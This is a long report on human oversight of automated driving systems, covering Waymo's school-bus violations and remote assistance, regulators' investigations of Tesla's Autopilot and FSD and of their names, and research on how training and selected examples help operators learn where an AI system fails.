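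The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour test in early December, for which the district supplied seven buses and Waymo two cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. The NTSB is also examining an incident on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026), another on 25 March.

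The incident on 12 January does not fit the recalled fault, because the car waited until a person had answered. In the recalled fault, the software moved the car on without human input. In both cases, a bus driver would see a Waymo car stop and then pass with the stop arm out. A school district could reasonably conclude that the update had failed, when it might have worked as intended but left another way for the same thing to happen. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance around school buses on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It wanted Waymo to explain the role of that assistance, the criteria for driving on, and how the company designs changes to the assistants' interface.

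In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the update was complete. This could be true even if the update lowered the monthly rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and nearly a year has passed since the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, a period that includes the summer holidays.

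### Whether to keep driving while the cause was unknown

The school district had proposed a simpler precaution on 20 November 2025, when it demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused to stop. The car that passed the bus at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January would have been off the road under the district's terms.

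In its defence, Waymo says its cars had hit nobody in these incidents, meet thousands of school buses a week across the country and are safer around them than human drivers. Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations is perhaps ten times that of human drivers. He suggests Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep away from stops.

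Neither side has published enough to settle the comparison. Waymo's count of encounters is national, while most of the known violations come from Austin, where the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Violations elsewhere are more likely to go unrecorded. The school district's police force says that about 98 per cent of drivers cited in the first semester were not cited again. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is harsh, because one company owns many cars, but it is still relevant, because every car with the same software can repeat the same mistake until engineers correct it.

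The case for a pause held regardless of who was right about the average. Waymo had identified one cause, but violations had continued after the remedy, and the hours of greatest risk were known. Waymo could have restricted the operational design domain for a few hours a day without diagnosing the problem, though it would have lost rides.

### How often the cars ask

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles need help. Tesla did not address the question in its reply. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility wrote that its figures change quickly and cannot be compared with other companies' because no standard definition exists. Motional gave proportions but no totals. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent.

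Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not "material", because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers, and that publishing the number would help competitors. The first argument has some merit, since counting those requests would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would exclude the requests the car resolved alone.

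Outsiders cannot tell from staffing figures how often Waymo's cars request help. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock and more than 4 million miles driven a week, each hour of an assistant's time covers about 340 miles. If each assistant handled 60 requests an hour, the cars would be requesting help about once every six miles, but at one request an hour, it would be once every 340 miles.

Averages would also hide what happens when many cars need help for the same reason. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, attribute the stoppage to the traffic lights being out, but do not report whether the cars had requested help or how long they waited.

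A simple model shows why such an event could overload the assistants. Suppose 500 cars each drive for one minute between dark junctions and wait at each one for an answer that takes an assistant 20 seconds. These figures are hypothetical, but the number of assistants, 70, is real. Together the assistants can give 210 answers a minute, so each car would get through a junction only once every 2 minutes 23 seconds and would stand still for 83 seconds of that time. If the same cars asked once every ten minutes, as they might on an ordinary day, they would need only 50 answers a minute and would hardly wait for an assistant to become free.

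Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, a method better suited to ordinary demand than to a citywide power cut. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Only the last of these measures reduces the number of requests.

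## Drivers of partly automated cars and what they are told

The buyer of a partly automated car needs only an ordinary driving licence, whereas Waymo's remote assistants pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. A partly automated car combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, with lane-keeping assistance, which steers within the lane. The driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the software cannot handle a situation. Uber's operators in Tempe had three weeks of training for much the same job.

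Tesla sells the best-documented partly automated cars. Its Autopilot steers and controls speed mainly on motorways, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) reviews research showing that owners learn about their cars' driver assistance mostly by trial and error and from the manual.

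### A fault the driver had already seen

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X, driving on Autopilot, crashed on a motorway in Mountain View, California. The NTSB found that the car's vision software failed to keep to the correct lane where an exit split from the main road. The car steered left into the unused wedge of tarmac between them. It no longer had a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph. The collision warning and automatic braking did not respond, because Tesla had not designed them to detect a crash cushion.

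Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. In the last six seconds before the crash, the car detected no hands on the wheel, and Huang neither braked nor steered. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. It named the system's limitations and the driver's distraction and overreliance as the probable cause. It also criticised Tesla's method of checking that drivers were engaged, which measured force on the steering wheel, poor evidence of where a driver is looking.

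Huang had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before, so he knew about the fault and where it occurred. No manual could have given him that much detail. He may have believed that Tesla had since corrected the fault, or he may not have noticed how close he was to the barrier. Either way, his knowledge could help him only if he was looking at the road.

### NHTSA's finding and the recall

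NHTSA closed its first investigation of Autopilot in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend. It noted that the car monitored whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, and that drivers who ignored its alerts would lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes, and reached a different conclusion. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 956 crashes before closing the case in April 2024. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with a permissive Autopilot. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

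According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer in time to avoid the hazard. The NTSB thought an attentive operator in Tempe would have had less time, 2 to 4 seconds.

These figures are good evidence that drivers were not supervising the car, but weaker evidence of what they expected it to do. The crash record would be the same whether a driver believed the car would brake or was simply reading a message.

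Tesla had recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023, while the investigation was still open. The company accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and described the recall as voluntary. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the steering function on and off, added checks, and let the car suspend the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Apart from the clearer alerts, the update did little to explain to drivers when the software would fail.

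In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing its own tests and crashes in updated cars. Digital Trends lists no outcome as of October 2026.

### The investigations of FSD

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded one of its FSD investigations, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis. It is examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or something else in the air has degraded the camera image, and whether it then warns the driver. A missing warning could mislead even drivers who know that FSD can work poorly in low sun, because they may still rely on the car to tell them when the sun is too low.

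The other investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million vehicles and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that it began with 58 complaints and incident reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

NHTSA has also closed an evaluation of cars that braked suddenly for no visible reason. It judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, though it did not rule out a defect.

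Crashes continue, but their causes are often unclear. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed this. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in federal records. The records are redacted, and a report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

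Tesla's main safeguard is now a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to its manual, this monitoring does not work when the camera is covered, the light is poor, or a hat or sunglasses hide the eyes. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that a version released to some owners in November makes monitoring available more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but less strict in the faster driving profiles. The first change addresses a known gap, but the second is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's finding about weak monitoring.

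The new version also adds a display that shows drivers what FSD is planning to do. Uber's operators had no such display. But the picture comes from a generative model, and it will help drivers anticipate errors only if it matches what the driving software has computed.

### California's case over the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) argued that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misinformed buyers. On 16 December 2025, the DMV announced that it had adopted an administrative judge's decision against the names (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

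Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports Tesla's defence that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. That is a reasonable complaint about late enforcement, but it does not address whether the names mislead people. *Tesla is given 60 days to fix deceptive Autopilot marketing* (Gülen, 2025) reports that, after the ruling, Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, dismissed the order and said that sales would continue uninterrupted.

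The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company time to change its marketing, and decided in February 2026 that Tesla had done enough. According to ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026), Tesla now adds "supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving and has stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing.

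Tesla says that the driver remains responsible and must supervise the car at all times, but Musk has weakened that message. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state.

### What regular users believe

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US group funded by insurers, surveyed people who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and reported the results in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). The survey covered 600 drivers, about 200 for each system, according to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*.

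Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do things like eating or texting with the system on than when driving unaided.

With samples of this size, chance could move each figure by up to about seven percentage points, so it cannot explain the gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* cautions that the owners also differed. Torque News reports that most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT Assist had roughly equal numbers of men and women. But even if every comfortable ProPILOT Assist user had been a man, only about 24 per cent of the men would have been comfortable. Age doesn't explain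 the gap either, because most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and Autopilot owners tended to be younger, yet both groups had high figures.

The names may have contributed, since "Assist" suggests help and "Autopilot" suggests a replacement. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the highest figure belongs to Super Cruise, whose name implies less automation than Autopilot's. Design probably matters too. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Super Cruise allows hands-free driving in some conditions, whereas the Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist systems it studied require hands on the wheel. It adds that ProPILOT Assist stays on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car. A driver who changes brands may therefore have a mental model that does not fit the new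 system.

### One car under two names

An experiment can separate the effect of a system's name from the effects of the car and its owner. Autonomous Vehicle International describes one in which 90 people drove the same vehicle. Half were told that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities and convenience. The other half were told that it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that focused more on its limitations and the driver's responsibility.

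The AutonoDrive group was more confident afterward, and some were overconfident. DeGuzman, who attributes the study to Singer and Jenness (2020), adds that this group more often expected the system to handle situations it could not and spent more time with their hands off the wheel. By contrast, whether people learned from a manual, a video or a demonstration made little difference to what they knew.

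The experiment changed the name and the tone of the training together, so it cannot show how much the name alone contributed. The combined effect may be more useful to a regulator, since buyers also see a product's name and marketing together.

### Forty-one limitations or two crashes

DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez compared two training videos, each about eight minutes long. The limitation-focused video listed 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control might not work and 21 for lane-keeping assistance. The responsibility-focused video showed only two situations, a slower car cutting in and missing lane markings. It played each one twice, first with a driver who was looking at a phone and crashed, then with a driver who was watching the road and took over.

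The first experiment, reported in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022), took place over video calls with 61 participants. They watched 16 dashcam clips, eight of which required them to take over from the automation, and said whether they would do so in each. They answered before training, just after it, and again at least four weeks later.

The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general leaning towards one answer. If *H* is the share of dangerous clips in which a driver takes over and *F* is the share of safe clips in which the driver does so needlessly, then

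sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and bias *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into its position on a normal curve. Suppose a driver takes over in six of the eight dangerous clips and two of the eight safe ones. Sensitivity is 1.35 and bias is zero. If the driver then takes over in seven dangerous clips and three safe ones, sensitivity barely changes, at 1.47, but bias falls to −0.42. That driver has become more cautious without getting much better at recognising danger. (These scores are invented.)

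Just after training, viewers of the limitation video leaned more towards taking over than viewers of the other video, but they were no better at telling the clips apart. The difference in bias had disappeared by the follow-up. People who had never used the systems got better at telling the clips apart after either video, whereas experienced users did not improve significantly.

The long list also discouraged some people. Seven of the 16 newcomers who saw it said they were less interested in using the systems afterwards, and one described it as "just a big list" of situations in which not to use them. The sample was small, and there was no statistically significant link between type of training and interest.

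In the second experiment, reported in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), 40 people drove a simulator with a distracting task on a screen beside them. All had an attention monitor that showed a warning after three seconds of looking away and beeped after four. Thirteen had seen the responsibility video, 13 the limitation video and 14 neither.

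DeGuzman reports that, before any sign of a hazard, the responsibility group looked at the task for three seconds or longer 75 per cent less often than the untrained group and 65 per cent less often than the limitation group. When they took over, they did so sooner than both other groups, even in the braking events, which neither video had covered. The limitation video had no measurable benefit over no training.

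Each group had about 13 people, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The 65 per cent reduction could plausibly be anything from 4 to 87 per cent. Training had no significant effect on the smallest gap to the other vehicle, so the experiment does not show that earlier takeovers made the drivers safer. Everyone drove soon after watching the videos, so the benefit might fade.

It is also unclear which part of the responsibility video worked. The video stressed the driver's role, but it also showed crashes, and watching a distracted driver crash may be more memorable than a series of captioned pictures. Testing a video that showed crashes caused by a few limitations, without mentioning responsibility, would help separate the two explanations.

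### Why a long list may fail

Drivers cannot easily remember 41 situations, and research that DeGuzman cites shows that they forget the limitations they never encounter. They encounter few limitations, and only three of the 25 participants who used the systems between the two sessions of the video-call experiment reported encountering one.

The 41 conditions can also combine, making 820 possible pairs and 10,660 sets of three. A camera might be able to follow good lane markings in low sun and faded markings under cloud, but not faded markings in low sun. A list that covered such combinations would be too long to read, but one that omits them suggests that each condition acts alone. Most entries also state only that the system "may not work", so a driver who has crossed a hundred wet junctions without trouble will reasonably stop treating rain as a warning.

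A list of known failures can even encourage inattention. Two participants who had seen the long list said they would feel more comfortable doing something else in situations where the system ought to work, and one compared such a situation to a green light. They had assumed that the list covered every situation in which the system could fail.

Knowing the limitations can still be useful. DeGuzman cites a simulator study in which drivers who knew that cruise control ignored stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. In another, people trained from an owner's manual took over faster than people who had six months' experience but no such training. These results suggest that a short warning about a common, recognisable failure can help.

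But even clear warnings do not protect every driver. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), participants received classroom training on the system's limitations and reminders to watch the road. Thirty per cent still hit an inflatable stationary car, mainly because they trusted the system to avoid it.

More recent work also found that drivers' knowledge can improve without their behaviour improving. In 2025 the AAA Foundation, a US road-safety charity, reported two experiments in *Effects of training content and approach on drivers understanding*. Every type of training made drivers' knowledge more accurate. Training with feedback worked best, and training in a car worked better than video. Yet no type led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the systems off.

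All these studies concern systems that mainly control the car's speed, its distance from the car ahead and its position in the lane. FSD also handles junctions, traffic lights and route choice, and Tesla changes it through software updates, so a list of its limitations would be longer and would go out of date sooner.

### What the law requires drivers to be told

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. It applies in countries that have adopted it under a UN agreement on vehicle approval, including EU countries but not the United States. Besides a manual, manufacturers must provide free, easily accessible information that a non-technical reader can understand. This information must explain both the driver's responsibility and the system's capabilities and limits, the two kinds of content that DeGuzman and Donmez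 compared. The car must also monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if not.

The regulation prohibits manufacturers from describing a system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do. Germany's transport ministry has called the name Full Self-Driving misleading, and Tesla has offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium have given the system provisional approval and that an EU vote could come in December 2026.

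The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for what an operator should know. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

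Neither article applies directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Lawmakers need only take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. Even if Article 13 did apply, it would suit private motorists poorly, because the instructions it requires are for "deployers", a term that excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A driver supervising a partly automated car therefore has a right only to a description of its limits, whereas a company that buys recruitment software will have a right to know the software's tested accuracy.

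## Experiments on learning a system's limits by watching it

Owners of partly automated cars learn about them mostly by trial and error, which works only if a system's behaviour reveals its limits. Researchers have tested how well people can learn a system's error boundary, the line between where it succeeds and where it fails, by watching it work. People learned some boundaries fairly quickly and others hardly at all. Several groups have therefore tried choosing what people see.

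### Supervising Marvin

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to supervise a simulated assembly line. An AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

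If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 80 per cent, so a worker should override Marvin wherever it is less reliable than that.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. This probably also removed some honest workers who had learned little, so the results may overstate how much an ordinary user learns.

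On average, workers' decisions improved with practice, but not smoothly. One worker was paired with a version of the AI, Marvin, that failed on every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those too, and made another mistake on a red one. She began to act as if colour made no difference only after about 45 rounds.

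Bansal and colleagues varied how simple it was to describe when Marvin failed. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as objects that were both red and square, than when it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also tended to fall when the objects had more visible features, because each error had more possible explanations. But adding conditions to a single combination raised scores, because Marvin then made fewer errors.

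They also varied how consistently errors followed the boundary:

| Marvin's error rate inside the boundary | Error rate outside it | Average gain from accepting outside it | Workers' choices over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved, but many were slow to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Hardly improved, with about half choosing well |

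The last row could mean that people struggle to learn a boundary when errors occur on both sides of it, or that they had little to gain from learning it. Accepting the system's answers outside the boundary earned only 1 cent on average in that version, so a worker who computed every answer lost little. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Marvin's supervisors also received feedback after every decision, whereas Uber's operators in Tempe could not tell whether a car that passed a pedestrian safely had labelled her correctly.

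*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* describes a large online study in which people played a cooperative game with an AI agent. Players who won more also estimated the agent's abilities more accurately. Good estimates may have helped them win, or skilled players may have been better at both. The paper argues that understanding the underlying technology is not enough and that people must also analyse the agent's behaviour. Ingenuity's team is a partial counterexample. Knowing that the software assumed flat ground gave them a better forecast for Flight 9 than the flight record could have, but they had designed the software and could simulate its errors.

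Evidence on the shape of error boundaries is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors paper published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When an update moves the boundary

A software update can invalidate what an operator has learned about a system's limits. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a person and a system can perform worse together after an update makes the system more accurate, if the new version fails where the old one succeeded. They call an update compatible to the extent that it still gets right what the old version got right.

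The payoffs from the Marvin game show how this can happen. Suppose a robot faces 100 crossings, 80 on gravel and 20 on sand. The old software fails on all the sand, and the operator has learned to handle sand without it. One update cures every failure on sand but introduces ten on gravel. Another cures half the failures on sand and changes nothing else. (The figures are invented.)

| Software | Crossings it gets right | Score if the operator keeps the old habits | Score if the operator knows the new boundary |
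|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 320 cents | 320 cents |
| Update with new failures on gravel | 90 | 120 cents | 360 cents |
| Update without new failures | 90 | 320 cents | 360 cents |

Both updates are equally accurate, but one cuts an unsuspecting operator's score by almost two-thirds. The operator still avoids sand, which the robot can now cross reliably, and sends the robot across gravel that it can no longer always handle.

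Standard training does nothing to prevent this, because it rewards overall accuracy regardless of which cases the software gets right. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed penalizing new errors during retraining, which lets engineers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

The penalty works only for errors that appear in the engineers' data. It might have missed Waymo's school-bus fault, because the new prediction software could have performed better when tested alone even though the whole car had a new fault.

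### One condition or three

Suppose a robot always fails on sand. Another robot fails only when three conditions coincide: sand, low sun and a slope. On the operator's site, 10 per cent of crossings are on sand, 20 per cent are in low sun and 15 per cent are on a slope, and these conditions are independent. (These figures are also invented.)

| Crossing | Share of crossings | Robot that fails on sand | Robot that needs all three conditions to fail |
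|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, high sun, level | 6.8% | Fails | Succeeds |
| Sand, low sun, level | 1.7% | Fails | Succeeds |
| Sand, high sun, slope | 1.2% | Fails | Succeeds |
| Sand, low sun, slope | 0.3% | Fails | Fails |
| Gravel, low sun, slope | 2.7% | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| All other gravel | 87.3% | Succeeds | Succeeds |

An operator who knows that one of these two rules is correct can tell which with a single crossing, on sand that is either level or under a high sun. But a real operator starts with seven possible rules, because the cause of a failure could be any one of the three conditions, any pair, or all three together.

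One failure on level sand under a high sun is enough to establish the sand rule, because no other condition was present. Establishing the three-condition rule takes four crossings, one that fails with all three conditions present and three that succeed with a different condition removed each time. If failures could follow any pattern, the operator would have to see all eight combinations of the three conditions.

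When operators rely on chance, they also see some kinds of evidence much less often than others. About one crossing in 15 settles the sand rule. The three-condition failure occurs in about one in 333, so an operator who watches 200 crossings has a 55 per cent chance of never seeing it.

This explains why Marvin's supervisors scored higher when a single combination had more conditions. At the game's prices, an operator who sends the robot everywhere loses 1.6 cents per crossing by not knowing the sand rule, but only about a twentieth of a cent by not knowing the three-condition rule. The result depends on the price of a failure, which was 16 cents in the game. If it were more than about $13, an operator who always sent the three-condition robot would lose money overall. A wrecked robot costs far more than that relative to the value of one crossing, so rare failures can matter most in the field.

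### Why layers produce combined conditions

Layered software tends to have boundaries that depend on three conditions because one layer can often make up for another's error. The robot in the riverbed might have avoided the boulder despite mislabeling the terrain if its wheels had gripped or the boulder had stayed in view. In Tempe, the rule that discarded tracking histories made the changing labels more harmful. Testing probably adds to the effect, because engineers are likely to find and correct failures with a single common cause, so the remaining failures more often require a combination of conditions.

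Different layers also fail under different combinations of conditions. One layer may fail when there is glare and a faded lane marking, another when there is a wet road and a sharp bend. The whole system's boundary is then a list of alternatives, the form that lowered scores in the Marvin experiments.

Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can look random when the machine uses features that the person cannot see. If the operator in the example never notices slopes, they will see the robot fail on 15 per cent of sandy crossings in low sun for no apparent reason.

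### Choosing what the operator sees

If a few rare situations carry most of the information, someone could select them for the operator. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers find groups of cases where a system performs differently and describe them to users. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues instead used the system's calculations to pick situations, then showed people what the system did in them.

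They start from the observation that most of a driver's small choices hardly affect the outcome. On an empty motorway, a slight change of speed makes no difference, but when the car in front brakes hard, only a few actions are safe. They call such a situation a critical state. Their method relies on *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward the software expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. A state is critical if

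max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − mean *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

where the maximum and the mean run over all possible actions and *t* is a chosen threshold. The left side is the expected cost of acting at random instead of choosing the best action.

Another definition uses how strongly the software prefers a few actions over the rest. This preference is informative only if engineers train the software to act randomly whenever its choice makes little difference. Huang and colleagues trained theirs this way but found the definition based on *Q* more reliable.

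To select examples, the researchers ran the software for 10,000 time steps and kept the 1,000 most critical. They sorted these into ten groups of similar situations and showed people the most critical one from each group, so that the examples would not all be versions of the same emergency.

### What viewers of critical states judged correctly

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to errors in a set of critical states. They divided 72 people into six groups and described to them software that played the video game Pong. Five groups each saw a hand-made set of critical states, and four of these sets contained an error. The sixth group was told only that the software won 95 per cent of its games. People who saw the software take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it significantly less. But trust did not fall significantly when the set omitted an important situation or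 included an unimportant one. Almost half of those who saw the set without errors still said they would take over in a situation like one they had just seen the software handle well.

The main study used two neural networks that steered a car in a simple motorway simulator. They crashed at almost the same rate, once per 700 time steps for the better network and once per 640 for the worse, but the worse one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled. Sixty people saw both networks in critical states, in randomly chosen states or in a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in nine situations, seven of them critical.

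People who viewed critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse network than from the better one. Those who viewed random states or the one-minute drive did not distinguish between the two. This result is useful because the crash records alone would hardly have separated the networks. But it combines all seven critical situations, so it shows more clearly that viewers distrusted the worse network than that they would have intervened at the right moments. Those who viewed critical states also rated the better network as more trustworthy, but not significantly so.

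People who viewed critical states were also less inclined than the other two groups to take over from either network. Huang and colleagues regard this as a gain in trust. It would reduce needless interruptions of the better network, but it could also lead people not to take over from the worse one when they should.

### HIGHLIGHTS

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) presents a similar method that produces short clips instead of single moments. The clips form a policy summary, a small set of examples that represents a system's behaviour as a whole. Amir and Amir suggested that such summaries could help people choose between systems or decide how much autonomy to give one.

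*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes the algorithm, which measures a situation's importance as the difference in value between the best and worst actions, max *Q* − min *Q*. As the system runs in simulation, the algorithm keeps a summary of a fixed number of situations, replacing the least important whenever a more important one appears. It also records what happened just before and after each one. A variant compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the summary can include different kinds of scene.

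The two measures can rank the same situations differently. In this invented example, a robot has five possible steering angles:

| Situation | The software's values for the five angles | Best minus mean (Huang and colleagues) | Best minus worst (HIGHLIGHTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ledge on one side | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Narrow gap between boulders | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 10 |
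| Deep sand that the software labels gravel | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9 | 0.2 | 1 |

HIGHLIGHTS gives the ledge and the gap the same score, although four in five angles are safe beside the ledge and only one is safe in the gap. A HIGHLIGHTS summary could therefore include many scenes in which almost any action would have worked.

In Amir and Amir's study, participants judged systems' capabilities more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS summaries than from baseline summaries, and more accurately still from the variant with more diverse scenes. But *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two systems of very different ability may act alike in the situations HIGHLIGHTS selects, so their summaries look alike. To help people compare systems, it proposes showing situations in which they act differently. This might also help with software updates, since an operator who already knows the old version mainly needs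 to see what has changed in the new one's behaviour.

Viewers also differ in how they predict what a system will do in scenes they have not seen. Some infer the system's goal and predict its actions from that, while others expect it to repeat what it did in the most similar scene they have watched. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people use different approaches in different contexts, and that a summary designed for the approach they are using can improve their predictions. A designer who misjudges which approach a viewer will use may leave out scenes the viewer needs.

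### Dangers the software does not recognise

The last row of the table shows the most serious weakness of both methods. Suppose only the sharpest turn would save the robot in the deep sand. With correct values, this situation would score as high as the gap between the boulders. But the software misclassifies the sand as gravel and predicts that every angle will work, so it scores the scene like open ground and leaves it out of the summary.

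The same approximations that cause a failure can therefore hide it from the operator. Critical states work well for showing a danger that the software recognises but handles badly, because the operator sees the wrong action on screen. When the software doesn't recognise a danger, the operator has to notice that it is missing from the critical states, and people in the Pong study largely overlooked such absences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method demands a lot of users, who must know the task well and work out from ten examples what else the software would treat as critical.

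Engineers could reduce the problem by selecting scenes from recorded failures or from an independent simulator with a more accurate model of the ground. This would help only with dangers that someone else already knows about. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers HIGHLIGHTS, critical states, and summaries built around the milestones a system tries to reach. A milestone summary does not depend on ranking dangers, but it describes the intended route, so an operator could learn where the robot is going without learning where it will get stuck.

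### Acting out a failed attempt

Some limits become known only when a robot fails, and the failure may be hard to interpret. A robot arm that grips a cup and then stops might be too weak to lift it, out of power or waiting for permission. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) programmed a simulated robot to act out what it was trying to do.

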